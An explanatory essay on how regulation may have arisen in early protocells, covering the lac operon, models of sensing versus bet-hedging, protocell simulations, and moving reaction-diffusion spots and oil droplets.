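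Rigid coupling also has drawbacks when it works. If a chemoton's membrane tears and needs 50 new molecules, the chemoton has to add 50 blocks to its templates to get them, whether or not it needs more template. If its food runs out and another kind is available, it has no second set of reactions to use that food. Nobody has found real chemicals that would do all the jobs in Gánti's scheme. Shirt-Ediss treats the scheme as a false model that is still useful for thinking about how cells are organised.

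The autogen, proposed by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, is simpler than the chemoton. Two catalysts each help make the other, and one of their reactions also yields molecules that assemble into a closed shell, like the shell of a virus. Once the shell closes around some of the catalysts, the reactions run out of raw material and stop. If something breaks the shell, the reactions resume and produce material for new shells. The autogen avoids swelling, starvation and waste by staying inactive while enclosed, whereas the chemoton has to feed and grow inside its membrane. Deacon also suggested a version whose shell weakens when food molecules stick to it, so that it would tend to open where there is food. This version comes closer to regulation, though its shell would still be both container and sensor.

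### Stability and second-order control

When a chemoton recovers its usual composition after a disturbance, no particular part of it makes the correction. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, argue that biologists often call this regulation when it is only dynamic stability. Enzymes, which speed up reactions, and membranes, which restrict diffusion, are first-order controls because they act directly on the cell's basic chemistry. In a dynamically stable network, these controls affect each other through the materials they supply and use up, and recovery results from their combined effects. Regulation also requires a second-order control, such as a repressor, that acts on the first-order controls.

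The distinction between regulation and dynamic stability changes how we should classify some proposals about early life. David Deamer, who studies the origin of membranes, suggested that as large molecules accumulated inside a protocell, they made its membrane leakier and let in more food. New membrane molecules would then reseal the membrane and slow the inflow. Deamer called this a primitive regulatory mechanism, but Bich and colleagues count it as dynamic stability because the adjustment comes entirely from the molecules whose growth needs adjusting.

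They set five conditions for regulation. The cell must make its own regulator. The regulator's activity must depend on its structure, not on how fast metabolism is producing it. A specific change in conditions must activate the regulator, not a change in its own quantity. The regulator must then switch the cell from one way of running its metabolism to another, and the new way must be able to cope with the change in conditions.

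Product inhibition, in which the product of a chain of reactions slows an enzyme near the start of it, is a good test of where the line falls. *E. coli* uses such a chain to make CTP, one of the building blocks of RNA. When CTP is plentiful, it binds to aspartate transcarbamoylase, an enzyme early in the chain, and makes it less active. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chain can produce 300 molecules of CTP a minute when the cell contains none, and 300/(1 + *N*/1,000) when it contains *N*. If the cell uses 100 a minute, CTP settles at 2,000 molecules. If use rises to 200 a minute, CTP falls to 500, and production rises to 200 to match. Without the inhibition, production would stay at 300 a minute, and a cell using 100 would accumulate another 200 every minute.

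Bich and colleagues classify product inhibition as stability rather than regulation, although they call it a borderline case. The enzyme that responds to the product also catalyses a reaction in the chain, and its response depends directly on how much product the chain has made.

Aspartate transcarbamoylase doesn't fit this description very well. Some of its subunits catalyse the reaction, and others bind CTP. If biochemists remove the CTP-binding subunits, the rest of the enzyme still works but no longer responds to CTP. A part that adjusts the catalytic subunits but does no catalysis itself looks very much like a second-order control. The enzyme still fails one of the five conditions, since CTP slows the existing chain without moving the cell to a different one. But the boundary seems to be gradual, which makes regulation easier to explain, because an enzyme that happened to bind its product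 could have come first and a separate sensing part could have evolved later.

### Riboswitches as candidates for early regulators

If RNA came before proteins, the first dedicated regulators may also have been RNA. Riboswitches in living cells are a possible model for them. A riboswitch is a stretch of messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, that changes shape when it binds a small molecule. One riboswitch in *E. coli* binds a form of vitamin B1 without the help of any protein. When the vitamin is plentiful, the RNA folds and hides the place where the cell would start building an enzyme that helps produce the vitamin, so the cell makes less of the enzyme.

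Groups led by Ronald Breaker and Evgeny Nudler reported the first riboswitches in 2002. Riboswitches that bind vitamin B1 occur in bacteria, archaea, plants and fungi, which suggests that they are very old. But genes can move between lineages, and large pools of random RNA often contain some that bind a chosen small molecule, so riboswitches could have evolved late or several times. Most riboswitches today also control protein production, and a protocell that ran on RNA alone would have made no proteins.

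A ribozyme with a binding site attached is a more plausible regulator for such a protocell. In 1997 Jin Tang and Ronald Breaker joined an RNA that binds ATP to a ribozyme that cuts itself, and found that ATP slowed the cutting more than a hundredfold. This shows that RNA can act as such a regulator, although they designed the combination, and in a protocell it would have had to arise by chance.

### The lac operon

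The lac operon of *E. coli* is the classic example of regulation in the strict sense. It consists of three neighbouring genes that the cell copies into a single RNA molecule. One codes for a pump that brings in lactose, the sugar in milk, and another for β-galactosidase, an enzyme that splits lactose into glucose and galactose. The third codes for an enzyme that the cell doesn't need to grow on lactose.

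As with the galactose genes, a repressor keeps these genes off when the sugar is absent. It sits on a stretch of DNA called the operator but comes off now and then, so even a cell that has never been exposed to lactose has a few pumps and a little β-galactosidase. The pumps bring in the first lactose, and the enzyme converts some of it into a closely related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose, the inducer, binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so the repressor comes off the DNA.

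That isn't enough for full production, because the machinery that reads genes binds poorly to this stretch of DNA without another protein, CAP. CAP attaches to the DNA only when carrying a small molecule called cyclic AMP, which is scarce while the cell is feeding on glucose. Glucose entering the cell also blocks the lactose pump, so less inducer forms. The cell therefore uses glucose first, and makes the lactose enzymes in large amounts only when it has lactose and no glucose.

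| Lactose present? | Glucose present? | Repressor on the DNA? | CAP on the DNA? | Lactose enzymes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Almost none |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Yes | Yes | Some of the time | No | Few |
| Yes | No | Rarely | Yes | Many |

The operon meets all five conditions set by Bich and colleagues. The cell makes the repressor and CAP. Bich and colleagues put the number of repressor copies at only about four per cell, and this number stays nearly constant, so the switch depends on what binds to the repressor, not on how much of it there is. When the available sugar changes from glucose to lactose, the cell switches to digesting lactose. This regulation isn't completely separate from metabolism, however, because one of the enzymes it controls makes the inducer.

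Biologists had known since around 1900 that some microbes make certain enzymes only when the food those enzymes digest is present. In the early 1950s Jacques Monod's group in Paris found evidence against a popular explanation, that the food itself moulded the enzyme. Some compounds made *E. coli* produce β-galactosidase even though the enzyme could not split them, while others that it could split did not trigger its production.

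Monod suspected that mutants that made the enzyme all the time were producing their own inducer. In an experiment published in 1959, Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Monod mated bacteria so that working copies of the β-galactosidase gene and its control gene entered cells that had neither. They added no inducer. If the receiving cells had been making one, they should have kept producing the enzyme indefinitely. Production began within minutes but stopped after an hour or two, and adding an inducer started it again. The new control gene had evidently begun to make something that blocked the β-galactosidase gene.

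In 1961 Jacob and Monod distinguished genes that code for a cell's working proteins from genes whose products switch other genes on and off. They guessed that repressors, the products that switch genes off, were RNA, but Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated one in 1966 and found it was a protein.

Their work changed what biologists thought a food molecule had to do. Lactose doesn't have to carry any information about how to digest it, because it only triggers a response that the cell has inherited. And since the inducer binds to the repressor and not to the gene, a signal doesn't have to chemically resemble the process it controls. Evolution can therefore connect almost any signal to almost any gene. But this also means that a cell can respond to a signal when the response is useless. IPTG, a synthetic compound, makes *E. coli* produce large amounts of β-galactosidase, which cannot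 digest IPTG.

### More reactions, more ways to fail

A protocell with only a few reactions has little to coordinate, but it becomes more vulnerable as it gains reactions. Suppose a cycle turns one starting molecule into two, and side reactions divert 5% of the material at each step. With 13 steps, each starting molecule yields 1.03 on average and the cycle can just grow, but with 14 it yields 0.98 and the cycle dies out. If the loss is 10% a step, the limit is six steps. In the simulations of *An ecological framework for the analysis of prebiotic chemical reaction networks* (2020), larger self-multiplying cycles also needed a faster supply of food to sustain themselves.

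Better catalysts would reduce these losses, but they wouldn't remove the danger of chemicals reacting harmfully with each other. Ten chemicals can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If one pair in a thousand reacts harmfully, a protocell with ten chemicals will probably have no such pair, while one with a hundred will have about five. Regulation can help by keeping one chemical in a harmful pair scarce while the other is in use.

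Larger networks also respond more slowly. Bich and colleagues point out that without a dedicated regulator, a correction has to spread through many local reactions. If each takes ten minutes to adjust, a disturbance that must pass through 12 of them takes two hours to have its full effect. A regulator that senses the disturbance directly can act on the right enzyme much sooner. Shirt-Ediss and colleagues add that a more complex protocell can behave in more ways, and that a random search among them is likely to fail eventually if the protocell's surroundings keep changing.

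Bich and colleagues claim that regulation, unlike a network's own stability, does not become less efficient as the system grows. That seems too optimistic, because the regulators themselves need coordinating. When Erik van Nimwegen compared bacterial genomes in 2003, he found that those with twice as many genes had nearly four times as many genes for regulating other genes. This supports the view that the need for regulation grows with complexity, but it also means regulation becomes a larger share of what a cell has to build and maintain.

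### Whether a steady environment would have been enough

Early protocells may not have needed regulators, because their surroundings may have been steady. A hydrothermal vent might have supplied the same chemicals at the same rate for thousands of years. *Properties of Random Complex Chemical Reaction Networks* (2013) presents a model protocell with a large random reaction network and no template. The protocell converted any nutrient it could process fast enough into much the same dense mixture, and it grew steadily with a wide range of membrane properties. Nothing in the model acts as a dedicated regulator, although the model makes the generous assumption that the network's main product can serve as raw material for the membrane.

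Living bacteria provide some support for the objection. *Buchnera*, a relative of *E. coli*, has lived inside aphid cells for more than 100 million years and has lost most of the gene regulators that its free-living relatives have. In steady conditions a regulator uses energy and brings little benefit, so a mutant that lacks it can do as well or better. Spiegelman's RNA lost its unused genes in a similar way.

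But an aphid, itself full of regulators, keeps *Buchnera*'s surroundings steady. Before life, only geology could have done this. Shirt-Ediss and colleagues doubt that any natural setting was steady enough, partly because protocells would have disturbed it themselves. As they multiplied, they would have used up one another's food and surrounded one another with waste. Some might then have fed on what others released, making their food supply depend on how their neighbours were doing. In the team's simulations, working regulators failed to evolve when the nutrient supply was constant but evolved in some populations when it changed quickly.

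Conditions inside a protocell also vary, even when the pond around it is steady. A dividing protocell splits its molecules randomly between its daughters, which can rid a daughter of parasites but can also leave it short of a catalyst. If the parent has ten copies of a catalyst, about one division in nine leaves a daughter with two or fewer. The chemoton simulations suggest that a network can recover from some of these imbalances without a regulator.

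The objection is therefore probably right about the simplest protocells, which could have relied on dynamic stability as long as they had one source of food and few reactions. It is much weaker for protocells that were crowded together, had spread away from a steady source, or could live on more than one food. The value of a regulator to these protocells would have depended on how often conditions changed and whether mutation could keep up with the changes.

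## When adjusting within a lifetime beats waiting for mutation

Suppose a lineage of simple cells lives on one food for a while and then on another, and needs different enzymes for each. The lineage can keep up in three ways. One is genetic tracking, in which mutants with the right enzymes outgrow the other cells after each change. Another is bet-hedging, in which parents have a random mixture of offspring, so that some will suit whichever food comes next. The third is sensing, in which each cell detects which food is present and makes the enzymes for it, as *E. coli* does with the lac operon.

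Genetic tracking is slow. Suppose a population contains a million cells with enzymes for food A and a single mutant with enzymes for food B. Cells with the right enzymes double each generation, while cells with the wrong ones halve in number. After food B replaces food A, the mutant's descendants need ten generations to outnumber the others, and by then the population has fallen to about 2,000. It needs another ten to get back to a million. If food A returns after only five generations, the mutant will have just 32 descendants, and they will start to die out.

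With bet-hedging, some cells are ready for a change before it happens. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, about one cell in a million in a fast-growing population of *E. coli* is a persister, a cell that doesn't grow. An antibiotic that kills the growing cells may spare the persisters, which can later start growing and rebuild the population. Persisters are genetically identical to the other cells, and their descendants include no more persisters than usual.

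In both genetic tracking and bet-hedging, new types arise whether or not they are needed, and conditions then determine which ones multiply. *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2017) represents both with one model, in which offspring differ from their parents with some fixed probability. When that probability is very small, the model behaves like mutation followed by selection. With sensing, by contrast, the change in the cell depends on the change outside it.

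### Long-run growth with an unreliable cue

Suppose the two foods are equally common and the food in each generation is random. A lineage that always has the enzymes for food A doubles in half the generations and halves in the other half. In the long run it doesn't grow, because the halvings cancel the doublings. We therefore can't compare these strategies using the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5, which is 1.25 and would imply growth of 25% per generation.

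The geometric average gives the correct answer. For two generations it is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1. For longer periods, we can average the logarithms of the growth factors. Mayer and colleagues explain that this measure is the relevant one because, of two large populations, the one with the higher average logarithm will almost certainly outnumber the other eventually.

Now suppose a generalist has enzymes that work moderately well on both foods, so that it always multiplies by 1.2. It easily beats the lineage with fixed enzymes. To see whether sensing does better still, let the sensor reduce growth by 10%, so that a sensing lineage multiplies by 1.8 when it makes the right enzymes and by 0.45 when it makes the wrong ones. Assume that all its members receive the same cue and therefore make the same mistakes together. If the cue is right in a fraction *q* of generations, long-run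 growth per generation is

1.8^*q* × 0.45^(1 − *q*) = 0.45 × 4^*q*

This is greater than 1.2 only if 4^*q* is greater than 2.67, so *q* must exceed ln 2.67/ln 4, or about 0.71. Sensing therefore beats the generalist only when the cue is right more than about 71% of the time. If the cue is right in seven generations out of ten, the sensing lineage grows 5.6-fold over those ten generations and the generalist 6.2-fold. If it is right in eight, the sensing lineage grows 22-fold. Much of this threshold is due to the harm mistakes cause, since even a sensor that used no resources would have to be right about 63% of the time.

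Bet-hedging is slightly harder to beat. If half the offspring have the enzymes for one food and half have the enzymes for the other, the lineage multiplies by (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 in every generation without any sensor. A lineage with a sensor does better only if its cue is right more than about 74% of the time. This result depends on the numbers chosen. A generalist that multiplied by 1.3 would beat the mixture, and if one food turned up more than 80% of the time, the best strategy without a sensor would be to give all offspring the enzymes for that food.

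The result also depends on the assumption that the whole lineage errs together. If each cell made mistakes independently, the lineage would multiply by 1.8*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*) in every generation, and sensing would beat the even mixture whenever *q* was above 59%. The cells that misread the cue would then serve as a hedge. Random events inside a small cell could cause independent mistakes. But a misleading chemical in the surroundings, like the IPTG that makes *E. coli* produce a useless enzyme, would make every cell err at once.

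A lineage can also combine sensing with hedging by letting only some of its offspring follow the cue. With a shared cue that is right 70% of the time, the best proportion in this example is 83%. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* gives a general rule for what such a cue is worth. It raises the long-run growth rate above that of the best hedge by the mutual information between cue and environment, a measure of how much the cue reduces uncertainty. In this example, that is

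ln 2 + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

as long as *q* is between 20% and 80%. A 10% reduction in growth costs −ln 0.9, or 0.105, on the same scale. The information is worth that much when the cue is right 72.5% of the time, so combining the two strategies lowers the standard only a little, from 73.7%.

### How long conditions last

So far the food has been random in each generation. If each food lasts for many generations, a lineage without a sensor does much better, because it loses heavily only after the food changes, while a sensor takes resources all the time.

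In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared sensing with random switching between types. In their model, random switching has two disadvantages. Some offspring always turn into a type that grows slowly in current conditions, and after conditions change, the newly favoured type takes time to become common. More frequent switching produces more slow-growing offspring but shortens this delay. The best switching rate is the inverse of how long conditions last, so if a food lasts 100 generations, 1% of offspring should switch in each generation. In a commentary, Kardar (2007) notes that a second group reached a similar conclusion by numerical methods.

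Murat Acar, Jerome Mettetal and Alexander van Oudenaarden tested this in 2008 with yeast that they had engineered to switch at random between two types, each of which grew faster in a different environment. Populations that switched often outgrew those that switched rarely when the environment changed rapidly, but grew more slowly than them when it changed rarely.

Kussell and Leibler also derived the most that a sensor can cost before random switching becomes the better strategy. For two conditions that alternate, each lasting about *τ* generations, and a sensor that is always right and works at once, the limit is

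*c*max = [1 + ln(*Δτ*/2)]/*τ*

Here *c* is how much the sensor reduces the growth rate, and *Δ* is the difference in growth rate between the right and wrong types, both measured in logarithms. In the food example, *Δ* is ln 4, or 1.39, and *c* is 0.105, so the break-even point is about 41 generations. If each food lasts longer than that, random switching beats even a perfect sensor.

The table gives long-run growth per generation in the food example. The mutation column assumes that one cell in a million has the enzymes for the new food when the food changes, and the switching column uses Kussell and Leibler's best rate.

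| Generations each food lasts | Rare mutants | Random switching | Perfect sensor with 10% cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.80 |
| 40 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 200 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.80 |

A lineage that relies on rare mutants overtakes the sensing lineage once each food lasts about 130 generations. When each food lasts 1,000 generations, it does almost as well as the best switcher, so evolving a special mechanism would bring little benefit.

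Sensing becomes more valuable when there are more conditions and they come in an unpredictable order, because random switching then produces many offspring suited to conditions that don't come next. With four foods in random order, the break-even point in the example rises from 41 generations to about 54. Kardar concludes that switching by chance is better when changes are slow or predictable enough.

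Predictability can favour either switching or sensing, depending on what the word means. Kussell and Leibler call an environment predictable when its conditions follow each other in a regular order, which natural selection can adjust switching rates to match. In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) use the word for an environment where a cue available in advance matches the conditions that follow, which is useful only to an organism that can sense the cue.

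Botero and colleagues simulated populations in which all three strategies could evolve. Temperatures rose and fell in cycles. Genes determined how much insulation each individual had, whether it responded to a cue, and whether it chose at random between two designs. Responding to the cue carried a fitness penalty. The team ran 100 simulations of 50,000 generations for each combination of speed and predictability in the temperature cycles.

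When cues were reliable and cycles were rapid, individuals evolved to adjust their insulation throughout life. When the cycles were somewhat slower, they adjusted it only once, during development. When cues were unreliable, populations tracked slow changes genetically but hedged against fast ones. They hedged in one of two ways. If individuals lived through a whole cycle, each had a fixed amount of insulation suited to the average temperature, much like the generalist in the food example. If they lived through only part of a cycle, parents produced a random mix of heavily and lightly insulated offspring.

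When the team changed the speed or predictability of environmental change enough to favour a different strategy, populations often died out, because they had to evolve the new strategy while their numbers were falling. A protocell lineage that had relied on mutation in a slowly changing pool could have faced the same problem if it drifted somewhere less stable.

Long-run growth rates don't measure the risk of extinction, which matters in small populations. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated populations of at most 100 individuals with two types: a fast type that multiplied quickly in good times and died quickly in bad times, and a hardy type that did both slowly. Growth was fastest when about 80% of offspring were the fast type, but extinction was least likely when almost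 all were the hardy type. The populations evolved a mixture between these two, which moved closer to the growth-maximising mixture when the limit on population size was higher. If early protocells lived in small, isolated groups, the calculations above would overstate the benefit of risky strategies.

### Experiments on predictability

The strongest experimental support for the importance of reliable cues comes from *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga that lives in very salty water and changes its size and contents when the salinity changes. For *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020) kept 32 lines of the alga for about 500 generations while a robot changed the salinity twice a week. They designed the experiment so that all lines had the same long-term average and range of salinities but differed in how well each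 salinity predicted the next.

The team then moved every line into both weak and strong brine. Lines that had evolved under less predictable changes differed less between the two, and predictability accounted for 62% of the variation in this response. The size of the changes seemed to matter less. Two groups with equally predictable salinities ended up with similar responses, even though one had gone through much bigger jumps.

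Four other lines were kept at constant salinity throughout the experiment and still responded about as strongly as lines from fairly predictable conditions. This suggests that keeping the ability to respond did little harm when it was not in use, though a small disadvantage could easily go undetected in four lines over 500 generations. *Buchnera*, by contrast, lost most of its regulators over more than 100 million years. Leung and colleagues measured the size and contents of cells, which does not directly show that a weaker response helped the cells grow.

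Other experiments fit the theory less neatly. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* reports that predictable conditions improved fruit flies' survival in the heat, while unpredictable conditions changed how they reproduced. In *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity under rapid and slow temperature*, half of the populations exposed to slow temperature cycles adapted to extreme warmth and half to a milder temperature. This looked more like hedging than the genetic tracking that theory predicted. The paper suggests that the temperature swings may have been too large for mutation to follow.

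Bet-hedging has also evolved in the laboratory. Researchers repeatedly selected for new forms of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, so that a lineage could survive only by changing again. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* reports that random switching evolved in 2 of the 12 lineages. According to the same paper, sensing is the better strategy where information is reliable, and random switching is better where information is lacking or changes too fast to process. Sensing is therefore useful only when conditions change neither too slowly nor too quickly. For example, a cell that takes an hour to make an enzyme gains nothing from detecting a food that lasts ten minutes.

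### A simulation of protocells with two foods

All these organisms already had elaborate machinery for responding to change. Shirt-Ediss and colleagues asked whether regulation could evolve in protocells that started without any. They simulated a chemostat, a well-stirred tank into which fresh liquid flows while an equal volume of the mixture flows out. The outflow carries protocells away, so a type persists only if it divides fast enough to replace its losses.

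The tank received two foods. In some runs both stayed at 200 units. In others each rose and fell smoothly between 40 and 200 units, one peaking when the other was lowest. The protocells had a separate enzyme to take in and process each food. Total enzyme was limited, so a protocell could have more of one only by having less of the other. It used some of what it gained from food on its enzymes and a fixed amount of upkeep, and grew on the rest.

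In rare divisions, one of the two daughters differed slightly from its parent. In the control runs, enzyme levels could change only in this way. In the other runs, protocells also carried a potential regulator, a small neural network. Its equations used the concentrations of both foods and the current enzyme levels to determine how fast each enzyme increased or decreased. This second-order control was inactive at the start and the team never trained it, so it could become useful only through random variation and selection.

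The team tried three speeds of change in the food supply. Genetic tracking depended on how many lasting variants arose in each cycle of that supply. A lasting variant is one that went on to produce further variants in the surviving lineage. One arose about every 25,000 time units in the control runs and about every 5,000 in the runs with potential regulators. The last column describes the simplest case, in which all protocells started as a single type that could eat both foods.

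| Length of one cycle (time units) | Lasting variants per cycle, control runs | Lasting variants per cycle, with potential regulators | Result with a single starting type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500,000 | 100 | 500 | Both groups tracked the food by mutation |
| 250,000 | 10 | 50 | Controls failed to track it; the others did so in bursts, by mutation and partly working regulators |
| 25,000 | 1 | 5 | Controls failed to track it; the others evolved working regulators, again in bursts |

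When the controls could not keep up with changes in the food supply, they kept roughly equal amounts of both enzymes and lived on whichever food was there. This generalist strategy was good enough for survival, but half the enzyme was of little use at any moment. A protocell that could shift all its enzyme to the more plentiful food could take that food in up to twice as fast. When the food supply was constant, enzyme levels either stayed near an even split or drifted apart, and regulators made no difference.

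The comparison between the two groups isn't entirely fair. Protocells with a network had many more features that could vary, so they produced five times as many lasting variants, which alone could explain why they followed the slow cycle with less delay. To find out what the regulators contributed, the team took a late protocell type from each cycle, put 100 copies into a new tank and turned off further variation. The type from the slow cycle did not adjust its enzymes at all. The type from the medium cycle responded properly when one food was more plentiful, but not when the other was. Only the type from the fast cycle adjusted both enzymes in step with the food.

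The figures in the table support the same conclusion. In the medium cycle, the controls failed to track the food even with ten lasting variants per cycle. In the fast cycle, the protocells with regulators had only five, so mutation alone probably could not have kept their enzymes in step with the food.

The second ecology began with two types, each able to eat one of the supplied foods and a by-product of the other type. When one food was scarce, its consumer could live on what its partner released. With a constant supply, each type came to rely mainly on its own food. In the slow cycle, enzyme levels again followed the food through mutation, and a regulator that the team tested by itself responded the wrong way, reducing an enzyme when that enzyme's food was present. Regulators contributed to tracking the food in the medium cycle and did most of it in the fast one.

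Even then, sometimes only one of the two types adjusted its enzymes, and sometimes neither did. The most extreme response, with each type switching completely between its two foods, never evolved. The faster the protocells took up a food, the less of it remained in the tank, so they gained less from making still more of the enzyme for it.

In the third ecology, the two types could feed on waste but could also compete for one of the supplied foods. This community was much more fragile. It survived with a constant supply or a slow cycle if it started with suitable metabolisms, but it collapsed in the medium and fast cycles. Working regulators never evolved. In the slow cycle, protocells with potential regulators adapted through mutation, and chance determined which type adjusted. In some runs the first type followed the changing food supply while the second lived steadily on its waste, and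 in others the second type adjusted.

Rapid change favoured regulation in the other two ecologies, and regulation might have saved the one that collapsed, but a population has to survive long enough for a useful regulator to arise. The single type and the mutually feeding pair each had a crude way to survive until then. Needing regulation is therefore not enough to make it evolve, and the first regulators may have appeared in protocells that could already survive without them.

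Regulation did not last reliably even where it evolved. Protocells with a useless network sometimes displaced those with a working one for a while, so tracking came in bursts. Shirt-Ediss and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the selection process, in which a new variant may do well at first for reasons unrelated to its regulator.

The simulation also makes regulation easier in several respects than it would have been for real protocells. The network required no resources to build or run, although the team acknowledges that a real one would have taken a significant share of a protocell's energy. The results therefore don't show how much energy protocells could have spared for a regulator, which determines whether regulation is favoured in Kussell and Leibler's model. The protocells also could not use bet-hedging, because daughters were identical except for the rare variants.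 Some of the populations that evolved regulators might have done as well by producing a random mixture of offspring.

The neural network is also abstract, in that it represents no particular molecules, and it allowed almost any link between food and enzymes to arise through small random changes. The team cites work suggesting that networks of chemical reactions can learn and store information without genes, but a protocell would still have needed a real substance that responded to food and altered an enzyme. The model also assumes inheritance, without which a useful regulator could disappear at the next division.

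Finally, the food supply followed a regular cycle, and the team expects irregular changes to be much harder to cope with. The tank was also well stirred, so every protocell had the same food around it at any moment. In still water, where food can be unevenly spread, a protocell could also gain by moving.

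## Simple chemical systems that move towards what sustains them

In 2023 Egbert and colleagues proposed that, before there were any genes, simple self-maintaining systems could have moved, or changed their surroundings, in ways that kept them going. They call such systems ante-organisms. In most accounts of the origin of life, behaviour comes later. Molecules copy themselves, selection makes them more complex, cells form, and only then does some lineage evolve the sensors and motors that take it towards food.

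In the usual account, the place where life began had to supply the right materials and energy and stop short parasitic replicators from taking over, without interruption, until selection had produced something sturdier. A system that could move would have depended less on conditions in one spot staying suitable. If one end of a pool became too acidic, a passive protocell there would fail, but one that moved to the other end might survive.

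Some things make their surroundings more favourable to themselves without moving. Ice reflects sunlight, which cools the area and helps the ice to last. Suppose, in a simplified version of Egbert and colleagues' model, that ice melts above 40 degrees on an arbitrary scale. In full sun, bare rock reaches 100 degrees, rock covered in white ice 50, and rock covered in black ice 150. If ice had no effect on temperature, it could survive only in sunlight below 40% of full strength. White ice can survive in up to 80%. Black ice warms its surroundings, but its limit is still 40%, because the warming fades as the ice shrinks. Egbert and colleagues proved that, in a wide class of systems, this kind of effect can widen the range of outside conditions in which something survives but can't narrow it. The proof covers whether any of it survives, but not how much. In sunlight at 35% of full strength, black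 ice would cover only 29% of the ground, while ice the colour of the rock would cover all of it.

An ice cap also stays where it is. The proposal depends more on systems that move.

### Spots that grow towards their food

A reaction-diffusion spot is a patch of chemicals that maintains itself without a membrane. In the standard computer model, named after the chemists Gray and Scott, a chemical V turns its food, U, into more V:

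2V + U → 3V

Fresh U arrives everywhere on a flat surface, V steadily decays, and both chemicals spread out by diffusion. If *u* and *v* are their concentrations, the rates of change are

∂*u*/∂*t* = *D*U∇²*u* − *uv*² + *r*(1 − *u*)

∂*v*/∂*t* = *D*V∇²*v* + *uv*² − *kv*

The first term on the right of each equation represents diffusion, and *uv*² represents the reaction. The constant *r* sets how fast food arrives, and *k* sets how fast V decays.

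Each reaction needs two molecules of V, so doubling *v* quadruples production but only doubles decay. For example, if *u* is 0.5, *k* is 0.1 and there is no diffusion, then where *v* is 0.3, V forms at a rate of 0.045 and decays at 0.03, so its concentration rises. Where *v* is 0.1, V forms at 0.005 and decays at 0.01, so it disappears. A dense patch can therefore maintain itself, but the spot is precarious because it dies out if something dilutes it too much. In a steady spot, V forms near the centre, spreads outwards and decays around the edge.

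If there is more U to the left of the spot, the reaction runs faster on that side and the spot grows there. But the supply of U diffusing into the spot limits its size, so as the left side grows, the right side runs short of U and decays. The spot therefore moves left by growing on one side and decaying on the other, much as a grass fire advances.

Froese, Virgo and Ikegami (2013), in *Motility at the Origin of Life*, tested this with a virtual pipette. When they added food near a spot, it moved towards the food, and when they added too much, it divided in two. When they removed chemicals from one side of a spot, it moved away, so they could chase spots around the surface. If the pipette came too close too quickly, the spot died out. Spots also stay apart because each uses up the food around it, so there is more food away from its neighbours.

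In uniform surroundings, a spot grows equally on all sides and stays still. The team found two ways to set it moving. In one, V decayed into a waste product that slowed the reaction. Once slightly more waste built up on one side, the spot moved away from that side and left a trail of waste behind it, which kept it moving. One spot spiralled into an area full of waste and soon disappeared.

The other way was to add a chemical W that feeds on V as V feeds on U (V + 2W → 3W). A small patch of W forms at one side of the spot. V then does better on the opposite side, so the spot moves that way, with W trailing behind as a tail. W is a parasite, like the shortened RNAs that crowd out working ribozymes, because it uses up V and contributes nothing to making it. Yet spots with tails spread into empty areas faster than those without.

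Where the surface was already full, ordinary spots crowded out the ones with tails. In another version, the team removed the food from a randomly chosen square, 0.5 units wide, in one half of the surface every 1,000 time units. Spots with tails persisted in that half. They travelled about 0.4 units between clearings, enough to cross most of a cleared square. When a spot with a tail divided, its offspring often had tails too, so selection could act on this trait, though the only inherited difference was whether a spot had a tail.

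These results all come from simulations, and U, V and W do not represent particular substances. In the laboratory, chemists have made reaction-diffusion patterns that move, but the main laboratory evidence for movement towards better conditions comes from oil droplets.

### Droplets that move towards alkaline water

*Towards an enactive origin of life* (Virgo, 2016) presents two droplet experiments as examples of lifelike chemistry. In the first, published in 2007, Martin Hanczyc, Taro Toyota and colleagues loaded oil with oleic anhydride and put drops of it into alkaline water containing soap-like molecules. At a droplet's surface, the oleic anhydride reacts with water and splits into more soap-like molecules. By chance, the reaction goes slightly faster on one side, which creates a difference in surface tension. The surface flows to even out this difference and drags against the water,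 which moves the droplet. The flow also brings fresh oleic anhydride from inside the droplet to the surface, so the reaction and the movement continue.

The reaction runs faster in more alkaline water, so if the water is more alkaline on one side of the droplet, the droplet moves in that direction. The researchers observed both this directed movement and undirected movement. According to Scientific American's *Oil droplets mimic early life*, the reaction also makes the water at the droplet's surface less alkaline, so a droplet that stayed still would worsen its own conditions.

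In the second experiment, published in 2009, Toyota, Hanczyc and others used droplets that contained a catalyst and took their fuel from the water. The droplets were 10 to 140 micrometres across and at first travelled at 3 to 40 micrometres per second. Tiny drops of waste oil gathered at the rear of each droplet and came off once they reached a certain size. A droplet stopped if waste covered its whole surface.

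Pure oleic anhydride probably did not exist on the early Earth. In *Droplets*, Hanczyc (2014) reports experiments with a mixture made by reacting hydrogen cyanide with itself and with water, which is closer to what prebiotic chemistry might have produced. The team added the mixture unpurified, although some of its ingredients probably hindered movement. The droplets still moved by themselves and followed chemical gradients.

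Researchers have measured the movement of droplets and, in some experiments, its direction. But most of the evidence on whether moving helps the surface reaction last longer comes from simulations.

### One response to many conditions

The movement of both spots and droplets depends on how fast their own reactions are running in different places. Egbert and colleagues call this viability-based behaviour, meaning behaviour that responds to how well a system is maintaining itself. Egbert's doctoral thesis gives the general strategy as a rule: if things are going well, carry on, and otherwise do something else.

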